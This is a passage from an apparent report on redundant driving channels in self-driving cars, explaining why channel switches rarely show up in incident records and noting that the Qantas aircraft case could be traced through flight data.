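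None of the road records or makers' descriptions discussed here identifies an incident in which a switch between driving channels helped or harmed. This is weak evidence about how often such incidents occur. If channel B takes over and brakes for a pedestrian whom channel A missed, the journey continues without human intervention and the company has no disengagement to report. A harmful switch might appear in a report only as unexpected braking or a planning error. To recognise either, investigators would need a log of every channel's plan and each choice the selector made. On the Qantas aircraft, recorded flight data and fault messages let the ATSB trace control from one computer to the next.
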